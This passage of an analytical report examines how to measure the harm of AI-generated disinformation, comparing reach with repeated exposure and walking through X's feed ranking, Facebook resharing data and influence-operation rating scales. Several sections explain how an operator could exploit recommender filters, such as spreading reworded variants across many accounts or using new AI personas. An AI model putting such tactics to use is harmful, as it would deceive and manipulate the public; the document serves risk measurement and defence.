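Flagged links had little total effect because they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. By contrast, MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that one mainstream article about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination received 54.9 million views. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but its headline strongly suggested the vaccine was to blame. CIDRAP identifies the article as a *Chicago Tribune* story and says it reached more than a fifth of Facebook's US users.

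This method gives repeat views the same weight as first ones. A harsh test is to assume that only the first sceptical story a person sees has any effect. The *Tribune* story alone reached about six times as many people as all the flagged links could have, even if no one saw more than one of them. It could therefore do as much harm with about a sixth of their effect per person. The 46-fold figure might shrink a good deal under this assumption, but wide reach could still outweigh stronger persuasion.

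The estimates have other weaknesses. The experiments measured intentions, and the researchers had to assume that a headline has the same effect in a busy feed as in a survey. The data left out videos, photos and text posts, so they cover only part of what people saw on Facebook. Mainstream stories such as the *Tribune*'s are not disinformation unless someone meant to deceive, but the same arithmetic would apply to a deceptive story that was as plausible and spread as widely.

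### Is the harm concentrated in a fringe?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate exaggerates how much false content the average person sees and how far algorithms are responsible for it. They read the research as showing that most people see little of this content and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who are strongly motivated to look for it. David Rothschild, one of the researchers, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who go to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

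Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the people who consume the most misinformation. Even 1% of American adults is about 2.4 million people, and a violent movement needs far fewer. This is some reason to count repeated exposures, because high frequency can help locate such groups. It doesn't follow that repetition made their members extreme, or that showing them a claim again would create new believers.

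This position is compatible with the Facebook findings, and Duncan Watts co-wrote both papers. A plausible story with very wide reach can lower vaccination rates slightly across a whole country, while a small group heavily exposed to false claims may be more likely to turn to violence. How a risk metric should count exposures depends on which of these harms it is meant to detect.

Critics dispute the claim that exposure is low. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden argues that exposure is higher if misinformation includes misleading content as well as outright falsehoods. The Facebook data support this, since unflagged sceptical stories had a far larger audience than flagged ones. Most studies of concentration count visits or links to websites listed as unreliable, so they would miss a misleading headline from a mainstream newspaper.

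Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reject the arguments that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on behaviour. The experiments with false articles and vaccine headlines show that a single exposure can shift beliefs or intentions. It is harder to establish whether these shifts add up to large changes in behaviour outside experiments.

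*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) tries to estimate the effect of exposure with an epidemic model of US counties. It concludes that exposure to antivaccine tweets reduced vaccination in the counties where it was higher. The model fits the data better than simpler ones that leave out vaccine hesitancy. But reverse causation is a problem for counties as well as individuals, because places where many people already distrust vaccines probably also see more antivaccine tweets.

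The evidence on concentration is also old and mostly American. The Twitter data come from 2016 to 2020, and the browsing data end in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. AI-generated campaigns might reach people outside the existing fringe or give the same fringe more material. Outside researchers may struggle to find out which, because platforms have been closing data-sharing programmes, particularly in the Global South, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*.

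## Where do threshold models fail when a recommender system chooses the feed?

Threshold models assume that a claim reaches people through their contacts. The Twitter studies of fake news and Russian propaganda did the same when they estimated what people saw from the accounts they followed. Many feeds no longer work that way, because a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, can fill them with posts from strangers. Threshold models can therefore be badly wrong about who sees a claim and how often. They may still be right that a second source persuades people more than the first, since that depends on the reader rather than the feed.

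### How X selects a post

X was the first very large platform to publish its feed code in detail, in 2023. It released a rewritten system in January 2026 and updated it in May and August. The documentation that X (2026) published with the May update describes how the main "For You" feed works:

1. The system gathers candidates. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across the whole platform for posts that match what the user has liked, replied to or shared.
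2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.
3. A model predicts how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of accounts the user doesn't follow.
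5. It picks the posts with the highest scores and removes any that break the rules on spam, violence and the like.

X's 2025 recommender gathered about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opened the feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that 35 posts end up in the feed and that a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would get 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 from these two terms. If the user doesn't follow the author, the system multiplies the score by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs an initial score a third higher to rank equally.

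An author's first post in a feed keeps its full score. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the same figures for the first three posts in older code, so this rule seems to have remained after the code was rewritten.

X's published code is good evidence that a rule exists, but weaker evidence of how strongly that rule affects what people see today. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depended on something X hadn't released, and all 30 ranking weights in it were set to zero by default. The August 2026 release includes weights, but outsiders can't confirm that the live system uses them. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI also doubts that releasing part of the code makes the feed much clearer. Other platforms may have different rules.

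### A share of which contacts?

An analyst needs a list of someone's contacts to apply a threshold defined as a share of those contacts, and a recommended feed doesn't supply an obvious list.

Suppose a user follows 400 accounts, none of which has mentioned a certain false claim. Five of the 35 posts in the user's feed make the claim, each from a different stranger, and no other post mentions the subject. Support for the claim is 0% among the accounts the user follows, 14% among the posts in the feed, or 100% among the accounts that have said anything about it. A threshold of 25% would give opposite predictions depending on which of these the analyst chose. A threshold of two accounts would be much easier to apply, because the analyst would only need to count the accounts making the claim, of which there are five.

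Even the accounts people follow change as claims spread. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (Han, Turrini and colleagues, 2025) tracked the follower counts of users involved in about 114 million retweets about COVID-19 over three years. Accounts that mainly spread misleading content tended to gain followers faster than those that mainly spread factual content, except around major events such as vaccine rollouts, when the factual accounts gained followers in bursts.

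A threshold model usually takes people's contacts as given and predicts which claims will spread. When a recommender system chooses the feed, the claims that spread probably also affect who follows whom. Someone who follows a stranger's account after seeing one of its posts gains a contact who may repeat the claim, so a single exposure can lead to later reinforcement.

### Exposure without ties

In a threshold model, a person can't see or adopt a claim until one of their contacts has adopted it. X's 2023 code had a similar rule. A stranger's post normally needed "social proof" to appear in the feed, meaning that someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author. Authors with a paid blue checkmark were exempt. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release still contained the code for this exemption, but the feed no longer used it.

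New accounts on X can now reach strangers without being connected to them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August 2026 code can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions to around fifteenth place in a feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. X presumably wants to give new users a chance, but a new AI persona would also qualify. Strangers' posts do face 26 visibility checks that don't apply to posts from followed accounts, and these would block some personas.

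Shared interests might produce some of the repeated exposure that threshold models attribute to overlapping friendships. The 2025 code used a system that sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities and helps match posts to viewers. Two people with similar interests could receive the same claim from the same ten accounts without knowing each other or following any of those accounts. The claim might then spread as it does in a clustered network, reaching each person many times, even though a map of friendships would show no cluster.

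In their work on concentration, Grinberg and colleagues, Eady and colleagues, and Tokita and colleagues all estimated exposure from follower lists. In a feed with many recommended posts, this method would miss every exposure from an account the user doesn't follow, so it could underestimate both the reach and the frequency of a claim.

### How one exposure leads to another

In many contagion models, a person's chance of seeing a claim again depends on whether another contact adopts it, not on having seen it once. In a recommended feed, a person's reaction to the first post affects which posts come next, because the system looks for posts like those the person has engaged with.

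This can strongly concentrate repeat exposures. Suppose 1,000 people each see a false claim once. Of these, 100 are interested in the topic and have an 80% chance of engaging with each post about it, while the other 900 have a 10% chance. Each time someone engages, the feed shows that person one more version of the claim.

On average, an interested person sees the claim 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times, and anyone else sees it about 1.1 times. The 1,000 first exposures therefore lead to about 500 more, which brings the average frequency to 1.5. About 41 people see the claim at least five times, almost all of them from the interested group. If the feed had distributed the 500 extra exposures at random, only about two people would have seen it that often.

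The operator in this example paid only for 1,000 first exposures, and the feed supplied the repeats. Doubling the reach to 2,000 similar people would also double the number who see the claim at least five times, from 41 to 82. A campaign that appears to pursue reach may therefore also produce a good deal of repetition.

However, engagement doesn't necessarily mean agreement. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research that found X's feed prioritised engagement above all else and showed people more of what they hate. Someone who writes an angry reply to a false claim could receive five more versions of it. That person would have a high exposure frequency but might reject the claim every time, although the truth-rating experiments suggest that repetition can raise belief somewhat even among people inclined to disagree.

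### Like counts instead of friends

On a social network, the like count on a single post can show thousands of apparent adopters. Someone who sees a post with 10,000 likes has had one exposure from one account, but knows that many others seem to approve.

It is unclear whether seeing like or view counts from strangers has the same effect as seeing friends adopt a belief. In Lee and colleagues' coupon experiment, people with no friends in common had little influence on each other, so anonymous likes may have little influence too. A high count might make an opinion look common without persuading anyone, as in Weaver and colleagues' experiments. Counts are also easy to fake. For example, bots have inflated the views of celebrity videos.

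Likes also affect how the software handles a post. In the 2025 code, the system fetched one of its scores for how well a post matched a viewer's interests only if the post had at least nine likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* describes another cut-off in older code, where one recommendation method could use only posts with at least 16 engagements.

Such platform cut-offs could create the kind of false threshold discussed earlier, where sharing jumps because more people see a post, even though no reader was waiting for more approval.

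In the August 2026 code, the main ranking formula uses the particular viewer's predicted reactions and doesn't count the likes a post already has. So an operator who buys likes might get a post past a cut-off and still fail to get it into many feeds.

### Repeats that never arrive

A threshold model assumes that if four friends share the same item, a person receives it four times. X's filters prevent much of this repetition.

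skills.sh's *X Algorithm Filters* quotes code from the early 2026 release. Every post has an ID number, and the system removes a candidate if its ID, or that of a related post, matches something the user has already seen. A separate rule removes repeat copies when several people have reposted the same original. Another keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation. If four friends repost a video, the "For You" feed will normally show it once.

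This removes the kind of reinforcement that Centola and Macy described. But if an operator posts a reworded version from a different account, it has a new ID, and nothing in these rules would identify it as a repeat. The filters could therefore block reinforcement by real friends who repost a video while letting through a set of variants made by one operator.

The penalty on repeated authors also gives operators a reason to use several accounts. If one account has five variants competing for places in the same feed, their scores are multiplied by 1, 0.625, 0.4375, 0.34 and 0.30. The multipliers add up to 2.7, compared with 5 if the variants come from five accounts. Using several accounts could therefore help a campaign even if readers are no more persuaded by several sources than by one, as in O'Donnell and colleagues' eyewitness experiments.

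X has some protection against near-copies. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a final step pushes down high-scoring posts that are too similar to one another. This might catch close paraphrases but do less against five different actors with different scripts. It also compares only posts competing for the same feed, so a variant could still appear the next day.

### One viewer and six videos

Suppose Maria watches to the end of an AI-generated video from an account she doesn't follow. The video falsely claims that voting machines in her county delete votes. The recommender system counts the full view as a sign of interest. Over the next two days, it shows her five variants from five other accounts she doesn't follow, each with a different speaker and wording. One operator made all six videos, and nobody Maria follows has shared any of them.

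| Way of counting | What it records |
|---|---|
| Threshold model based on ties | No adopting contacts, no exposure and no chance of adoption |
| View counters | Six impressions, one on each of six posts |
| Reach of each post, added up | Six people |
| Count for each claim | One person, six exposures and six apparent sources |

The tie-based model misses the campaign completely, view counters don't show how many people watched, and adding up reach gives a wrong answer. Only the exposure count for each claim shows that one person saw the same thing repeatedly.

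If one account had posted two of the videos, there would be six exposures from five sources, and the two models that Mønsted and colleagues fitted to data from their Twitter bots would use different counts.

None of these counts measures whether Maria believes the claim. If the videos worked like the trivia that Fazio and colleagues texted to people, her truth rating would be about 0.65 points higher on a six-point scale after six videos than after one. But she may have watched the first video to the end because it was absurd, and in that case the later ones might have very little effect.

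### A billion reshared posts

Facebook's 2020 feed fit the assumptions of threshold models much more closely. Apart from adverts, it showed people only posts from friends and from the Pages, Groups and accounts they followed. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1.02 billion posts that American adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Its detailed data cover the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, which received 54.5% of all views.

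Even on this feed, broadcasting to a wide audience brought more views than sharing between friends. The table shows how many of these widely reshared posts received at least 100,000 views. Pages are public profiles for organisations, celebrities and the like, and can have any number of followers, while an ordinary user can have at most 5,000 friends.

| Who posted it | All posts | Posts that fact-checkers rated false |
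|---|---|---|
| Page | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| Ordinary user | 8.2% | 2.7% |

False posts mostly took the less effective route. Ordinary users started 89% of the roughly 114,000 false posts in the detailed data. These posts spread more slowly than others, through longer chains and with fewer reshares at each step. About 1% of users did most of the resharing of misinformation, but the misinformation received millions of views.

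These data can't show whether anybody needed reinforcement, so the long chains of friends don't confirm threshold models. The researchers linked each reshare only to the post the user clicked to reshare, even if the user had seen the same content from several friends. If someone copied the text into a new post, that broke the chain. To protect privacy, Facebook also provided the data by post, so the researchers couldn't tell how often the same person saw the same claim.

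González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's moderation explains the long chains better than any property of the false claims does. Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but ordinary users faced no comparable penalty at the time, so misinformation spread through them instead.

Changes over time also suggest that the platform influenced how far false posts spread. Between July and the start of December, the number of widely reshared false posts fell by about 90%, compared with 30% for all widely reshared posts. Daily views of the false posts dropped from around 50 million in early July to almost none just before the election. Views rose again after Facebook began to withdraw its emergency measures.

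It seems unlikely that people suddenly needed far more reinforcement as an election approached. The researchers couldn't prove that moderation caused the drop, because they didn't have a full record of what Facebook did. Still, an analyst who fitted a threshold model to the July data, with fixed ties and no moderation, would have had no reason to expect the drop.

### What feed experiments add

A feed built on predicted engagement favours some kinds of content over others. Bekavac and Mayer cite a randomised experiment in which X's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. During the 2024 US presidential election, researchers created new accounts and found that their default feeds leaned to the right. The accounts had no history of friendships or interests that could explain the lean.

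Such experiments are good evidence that the feed changes what people see. They are much less informative about the effect of repeated exposure, because changing the algorithm affects thousands of posts at once. If people's opinions shift, the cause could be more repetition, more sources, angrier posts or less news.

A 2023 Facebook experiment by Nyhan and others, cited in Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. If constant reinforcement from people who agree were sustaining those attitudes, we would expect some change. But political attitudes are usually older and firmer than belief in a recent rumour, so this is only weak evidence about false claims.

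### Models that include a recommender

Li and Gao also built one of the more detailed models that combine a recommender with contagion. They reconstructed the ranking system X published in 2023, added it to a simulation of posts spreading between users, and adjusted the simulation to match posts about the 2024 US election. They could then change one part of the ranking and see how that affected posts that link to unreliable websites.

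They focused on the weighted sum. In 2023, X's weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The table compares two invented posts.

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0.34 |
| B | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 0.37 |

Post B ranks higher although people are much less likely to reply to it, because quick reactions make up for the missing replies. Li and Gao argue that ranking posts this way helps unreliable content. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for those linking to unreliable sites and 46.4% for those linking to reliable ones.

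Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, and sometimes widened it. It worked better to hold back a post's score unless the system predicted enough replies and quotes, which take more effort than a like. This reduced exposure to unreliable content without reducing overall engagement.

The rule is itself a kind of threshold, and it shows how much a claim's spread can depend on a design choice. In Wan and colleagues' model, a claim spreads further if people have more contacts or respond more strongly, whereas in Li and Gao's simulation, changing only the ranking formula changes how many people the same posts reach. The simulation's results depend on the assumption that a reply is more thoughtful than a like, which is doubtful for angry replies. They also concern exposure to unreliable sources, so they don't show whether repeated exposure makes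 anyone believe a claim.

Earlier models tend to treat the recommender more simply. Li and Gao describe one by Acemoglu and others, in which a platform that maximizes engagement steers people into like-minded bubbles, which makes misinformation spread further. To compare reach with repetition, a model would also need to treat variants as one claim, count each person's exposures to it, and apply a measured response curve to that count.

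### Where ties still matter

Threshold models fit group chats much better than recommended feeds. Members of an ordinary chat see one another's messages in order, with no ranking. If three people forward the same video, it appears three times under three familiar names. The membership list also gives the group's size, so five people in a chat of 20 are 25% of the group. Participants in the coupon experiment, the best evidence for reinforcement so far, had similar ties to one another.

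Threshold models only partly fit closed communities on large platforms. Half of the Facebook Groups in González-Bailón and colleagues' data had fewer than about 380 members, few enough for regulars to recognise one another. But people often see Group posts in their main feed, where the platform decides which ones to show. Threshold models work better for feeds that simply list posts from followed accounts. EU law requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, although people have to choose it.

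Ties also affect ranking in X's recommended feed. Original posts from followed accounts avoid the 0.75 multiplier. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. For a post with a 2% chance of a reply, this raises the reply's contribution to the score from 0.1 to 0.4. X therefore gives a large advantage to friends whom a user is likely to answer, who may also have the most influence on that user.

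Recommended feeds and group chats can also combine to produce repeated exposure. Suppose a feed shows a false video to a random 1% of a country's population, and everyone who sees it mentions it in a chat of 20 people. About one chat in 1,000 will have at least three members who mention it. If the feed shows the video to 10% of the population instead, about one chat in three will. Ten times the reach produces roughly 320 times as many chats in which people hear the claim from at least three friends, each of whom seems to have come across it independently.

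Real feeds don't pick people at random, and friends with similar interests are more likely to see the same video. That would probably make the difference smaller, because even a video with little reach would sometimes appear to several members of one chat. Many people who see a video also never mention it. But if people need to hear a claim from several friends, an operator may not have to target the same people repeatedly. It could show the claim once to enough people, who might then repeat it to their friends.

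## How should a misuse risk metric count exposures?

Investigators, platforms and AI developers usually judge the danger of AI-generated disinformation with measures that don't record how often the same person sees the same claim. Advertisers worked out how to account for repetition decades ago. They count how many people had one exposure, two exposures and so on, then multiply each count by the effect of that many exposures. For disinformation, both the counts and the effects are hard to get.

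### Rating operations by how far they break out

OpenAI rates the influence operations it exposes on a scale that its investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by where they spread and who amplifies them.

| Category | What the operation has achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
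| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

None of the categories depends on how many people saw a claim or how often. Nimmo wanted investigators to be able to rate an operation as soon as it appears, using evidence that anyone can check. Outsiders can see that a newspaper has repeated a story, but not who has read it.

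The category can therefore be a poor guide to audience size. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5, making it the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. One politician's public response could be enough for that rating, however few people had read the story. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI put the fake research institute with borrowed experts at the low end of Category 3, although most of its posts got few views.

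Operators can also fake the evidence behind a rating. OpenAI originally put Stop News, the Russian operation behind Newstop Africa, in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

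*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that aim to go viral, but not for those that work by building relationships within a community. One of its examples is a business that used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake political personas for clients. Anthropic exposed this business in April 2025 and called for new ways to evaluate such operations. A similar operation could repeat a message to a few hundred people for months and stay in Category 1.

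Other frameworks measure different things. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several and finds that they use different words for impact. One of them, the Impact-Risk Index, scores how viral a single hoax is and how much engagement it gets.

### Counting views

Platforms tend to report views. Meta's prevalence figure and YouTube's violative view rate both estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Suppose 10 million users each see 100 posts, and 0.1% of those billion views are of a false claim. The share would be the same whether 1 million people each saw the claim once or 10,000 people each saw it 100 times.

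The EU's disinformation code became part of Digital Services Act enforcement in July 2025. Platforms that sign it are asked to report views of manipulative content and engagement with that content. These figures also don't separate reach from repetition.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a 2026 study with the University of Westminster, classifies content by the harm it could do. It covers 112 items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false or misleading impression, but only 46 had substantial potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. A metric that gave every view of a false item the same weight would not reflect this difference.

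Full Fact recognises that an item can do harm through the cumulative effect of repeated exposure "to that or similar claims". To measure that effect, researchers would have to count exposures per person and decide which claims are similar enough to count together.

### What AI developers measure

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions about severe risks from new models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other measures, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

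Regulation has since brought the subject back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy this code and a Californian law, counts influence operations and election interference as harmful manipulation. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

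The same framework counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This standard is hard to apply to a rumour that slightly changes what millions of people believe.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a level for harmful manipulation, though it too is exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably follow. This definition fits chatbot conversations much better than social media feeds, because someone who reads nine AI-written posts has not interacted with the model that wrote them.

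### A general formula

Let *N*(*n*) be the number of people who see a claim exactly *n* times, and let *f*(*n*) be the effect of *n* exposures on one of them, compared with no exposure. The total effect is:

Effect = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *N*(*n*) × *f*(*n*) = *N*(1) × *f*(1) + *N*(2) × *f*(2) + *N*(3) × *f*(3) + …

The usual metrics are special cases of this formula, each with its own assumption about the response curve.

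| Metric | When it is proportional to the total effect |
|---|---|
| Reach | The first exposure has the full effect and repeats add nothing |
| Impressions | Every exposure adds the same amount |
| Effective reach, with a minimum of three exposures | The first two exposures do nothing, the third has the full effect and later ones add nothing |

Choosing a metric therefore means choosing a response curve, explicitly or not. The Facebook vaccine study, for example, assumed the curve in the second row.

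Cannon, Leckenby and Abernethy (1996), in *Modeling Advertising Media Effectiveness*, recommended the same formula for advertising. Most media planners then relied on effective reach, typically with a minimum of three exposures. Cannon and colleagues objected that some people respond to one advertisement and others need many more than three. The rule also assumed an S-shaped response curve, but most of the evidence pointed to diminishing returns. Marketing Dictionary's *Effective Frequency* still describes the idea, explaining that it assumes the first few exposures may have little effect.

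In one of the paper's examples, 31.6% of the target population saw an advertisement once and 1.0% saw it twice. If 16.55% of people recognise the message after one exposure and 61.92% after two, about 5.9% of the population will recognise it. The example also shows that a guessed curve can easily mislead. The second exposure adds 45 percentage points and the first adds fewer than 17, so the curve gets steeper at first, although the paper presents it as showing diminishing returns.

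A misuse risk metric should account for how exposures are distributed across people, not just the average number per person reached (the average frequency). Google's advertising model Meridian applies a response curve to average frequency and multiplies the result by reach, which works well only if most people are close to the average. Suppose each exposure to a false story has a 5% chance of persuading someone. If 1 million people each see it nine times, about 370,000 are persuaded. If 900,000 see it once and 100,000 see it 81 times, the average frequency is still nine, but only about 143,000 are persuaded.

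Any metric based on exposures faces a deeper objection. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess influence is to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise. The formula partly answers this, because a randomised experiment can measure *f*(*n*) against a group with no exposure. But if the experiment measures truth ratings, it estimates the effect on belief, and the effect on behaviour could be much smaller.

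### Nine million impressions

The two campaigns described at the beginning each have 9 million impressions. The broad campaign shows a claim once to 9 million people, and the narrow one shows it nine times to 1 million. Using the gains from Hassan and Barber's first experiment (0.51 points after one showing and 0.93 after nine), the formula gives a total gain of 4.59 million rating points for the broad campaign and 0.93 million for the narrow one.

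For the narrow campaign, reach understates the effect by a factor of 1.8, because it treats each person as if they had seen the claim once, which gives 0.51 million points. Impressions overstate the effect by a factor of 4.9, because they give all nine exposures the value of the first, for a total of 4.59 million points. The gains in Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 0.62 and 1.14 points, lead to almost the same factors.

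The first gain is so large that the narrow campaign couldn't have the larger total effect under any response curve. Nine showings would have to raise the average rating by more than 4.59 points, but new statements already scored 3.76 on a scale that ends at 6. More generally, showing a statement nine times to one person can't have a larger total effect than showing it once to each of nine people if the first exposure has more than a ninth of the largest possible effect.

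These figures are for trivia, and the effect on news headlines is smaller. If it is smaller by the same proportion at every number of exposures, the broad campaign still has 4.9 times the effect of the narrow one; otherwise, the ratio could change.

### When repetition wins

Rating points also don't measure how many people adopt a claim. The next table uses assumed chances of adoption, since nobody has measured the actual chances for false claims. In the table, each exposure comes from a different source, and every campaign has 9 million impressions.

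| Chance of adoption at each exposure | 9 million people, once | 4.5 million people, twice | 3 million people, three times | 1 million people, nine times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 450,000 | 439,000 | 428,000 | 370,000 |
| 5% for the first source, 10% for each further one | 450,000 | 653,000 | 692,000 | 591,000 |
| 20% for the first source, 40% for each further one | 1,800,000 | 2,340,000 | 2,136,000 | 987,000 |

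If each exposure has a constant 5% chance of producing an adopter, one exposure for each of 9 million people produces more adopters than nine exposures for each of 1 million, as wider reach always does under simple contagion. If the chance doubles from the second source on, nine exposures for each of 1 million people produce more.

In the last row, the chance also doubles, but the order reverses again. The narrow campaign can't gain more than 1 million adopters, because it reaches only 1 million people. Most of them adopt the claim after two or three exposures, so later exposures convert almost nobody. The broad campaign gains 1.8 million adopters from first exposures alone.

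So which campaign wins depends on both the strength of reinforcement and the chance of adoption at the first exposure. If that first chance is 5%, each later exposure must have a 6.6% chance for the narrow campaign to beat the broad one. If it is 10%, each must have about a 24% chance. Above 11.1%, the narrow campaign can't win even if the second exposure convinces everyone.

In both rows with reinforcement, two or three exposures per person produce more adopters than either one or nine. A metric that rises steadily with frequency would rank the campaign with nine exposures as the most dangerous, although it is not the most effective in any row of the table.

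Repeated exposure could also make people less likely to adopt a claim. Wan and colleagues mention that a rumour may become less satisfying to spread once many people know it. If the chance of adoption falls from 5% for the first source to 2% for each further one, the narrow campaign gains only about 192,000 adopters.

#### Counting exposures is not the same as predicting spread

The 6.6% needed here is about 1.3 times the first chance of 5%, well below the near-doubling in Wan and colleagues' network model. The table fixes exposures at 9 million, so it leaves out the onward spread that gives reach a further advantage in a network.

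The formula can still include exposures that come from readers sharing the content, as long as someone counts them. If a man sees a false video in his feed and then gets it from two friends, he belongs in *N*(3). A count made after a campaign therefore includes onward spread, but an analyst who wants to predict the count beforehand needs a model of the network and the recommender system.

### What to report

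A useful report would give enough information for readers to apply different response curves, rather than combine everything into one score. For each false claim, it would contain:

- **The number of people reached.** Platforms should remove duplicate accounts where they can, and estimate how many of the remaining accounts are bots.
- **The distribution of exposures.** This is *N*(*n*) for the claim in all its versions, within a stated period. An average is not enough.
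- **The number of apparent sources.** For people with several exposures, the report should show whether they came from one account or many, and whether the posts quoted the same expert or witness.
- **Prior belief.** Surveys can estimate how many people in each exposure group believed the claim before they saw it.

The report also has to define an exposure. Cannon and colleagues distinguish an opportunity to see an advertisement from seeing it. They cite research in which television viewers looked at the screen for 62.3% of programme time but 32.8% of advertising time. For a feed, a platform could count an exposure only when a post stays on screen for a minimum time, and publish that minimum.

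Measured frequency depends on the time period. Someone who sees a claim once a week for four weeks has four exposures in a 28-day period, but only one in each weekly period. Advertisers often use a 13-week period. Since the effect of repetition on belief fades over time, platforms could publish frequency over both a short period and a long one. Google's advertising model has no sharp cutoff and instead weights past exposures by how long ago they occurred. A disinformation metric could do the same if researchers measured how fast the effect fades.

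Here is an invented report for a claim that reached 1 million people in 28 days. The last two columns use the 5% and 10% chances from above and are based on the assumption that each repeat from a source has the same 5% chance if the reader has heard the claim only from that source.

| Exposures | People | Already believed the claim | New believers if one source made every post | New believers if every post had a different source |
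|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 10% | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 30% | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| 9 | 50,000 | 70% | 5,500 | 8,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 57,000 | about 69,000 |

Multiplying by 5%, an analyst who knew only the reach of 1 million people would estimate 50,000 new believers, and one who knew only the 1.7 million impressions would estimate 85,000. The full report gives 57,000 to 69,000 under these assumptions, and the width of that range shows how much the number of sources matters.

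The people with nine exposures account for about 26% of impressions but only 10–13% of new believers, mostly because so many of them already believed the claim. A platform trying to find groups at risk of violence might still care most about these people, in which case it should look at their row rather than the total.

### Can anyone collect these numbers?

#### Data access

Only platforms have the data for such a report. EU law already lets vetted researchers request some data from very large platforms. But platforms may be reluctant to publish figures that make them look bad, so regulators might have to require the report and have someone independent check it.

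No single platform records every exposure to a claim. If two platforms each report that 1 million people saw a claim, the combined reach is between 1 million and 2 million, and people who saw it on both had more exposures than either platform recorded. Researchers could use surveys to ask people where else they saw the claim, though people don't reliably remember things they scrolled past.

#### Privacy

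A platform can count exposures internally and publish only the number of people in each exposure group, such as 1, 2, 3–4, 5–8 and 9 or more. It doesn't need to report which political claims each person has seen, which would be sensitive, or which ones they believe, which would be even more so. Grouping loses fairly little information if belief rises by about the same amount with each doubling of exposures, as in Fazio and colleagues' text-message experiment.

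The platform could also add small random errors to the totals. An error of a few hundred barely affects a count of 50,000 people, but it matters much more when only a few dozen people have very many exposures. Those people are also the easiest to identify from a report. Platforms might have to merge such a small group with a larger one, even though that hides the most extreme exposure.

Data on prior beliefs should come from surveys of volunteers. If platforms inferred these beliefs from people's activity, they would have to build political profiles of their users to measure the harm of disinformation.

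#### Matching paraphrases

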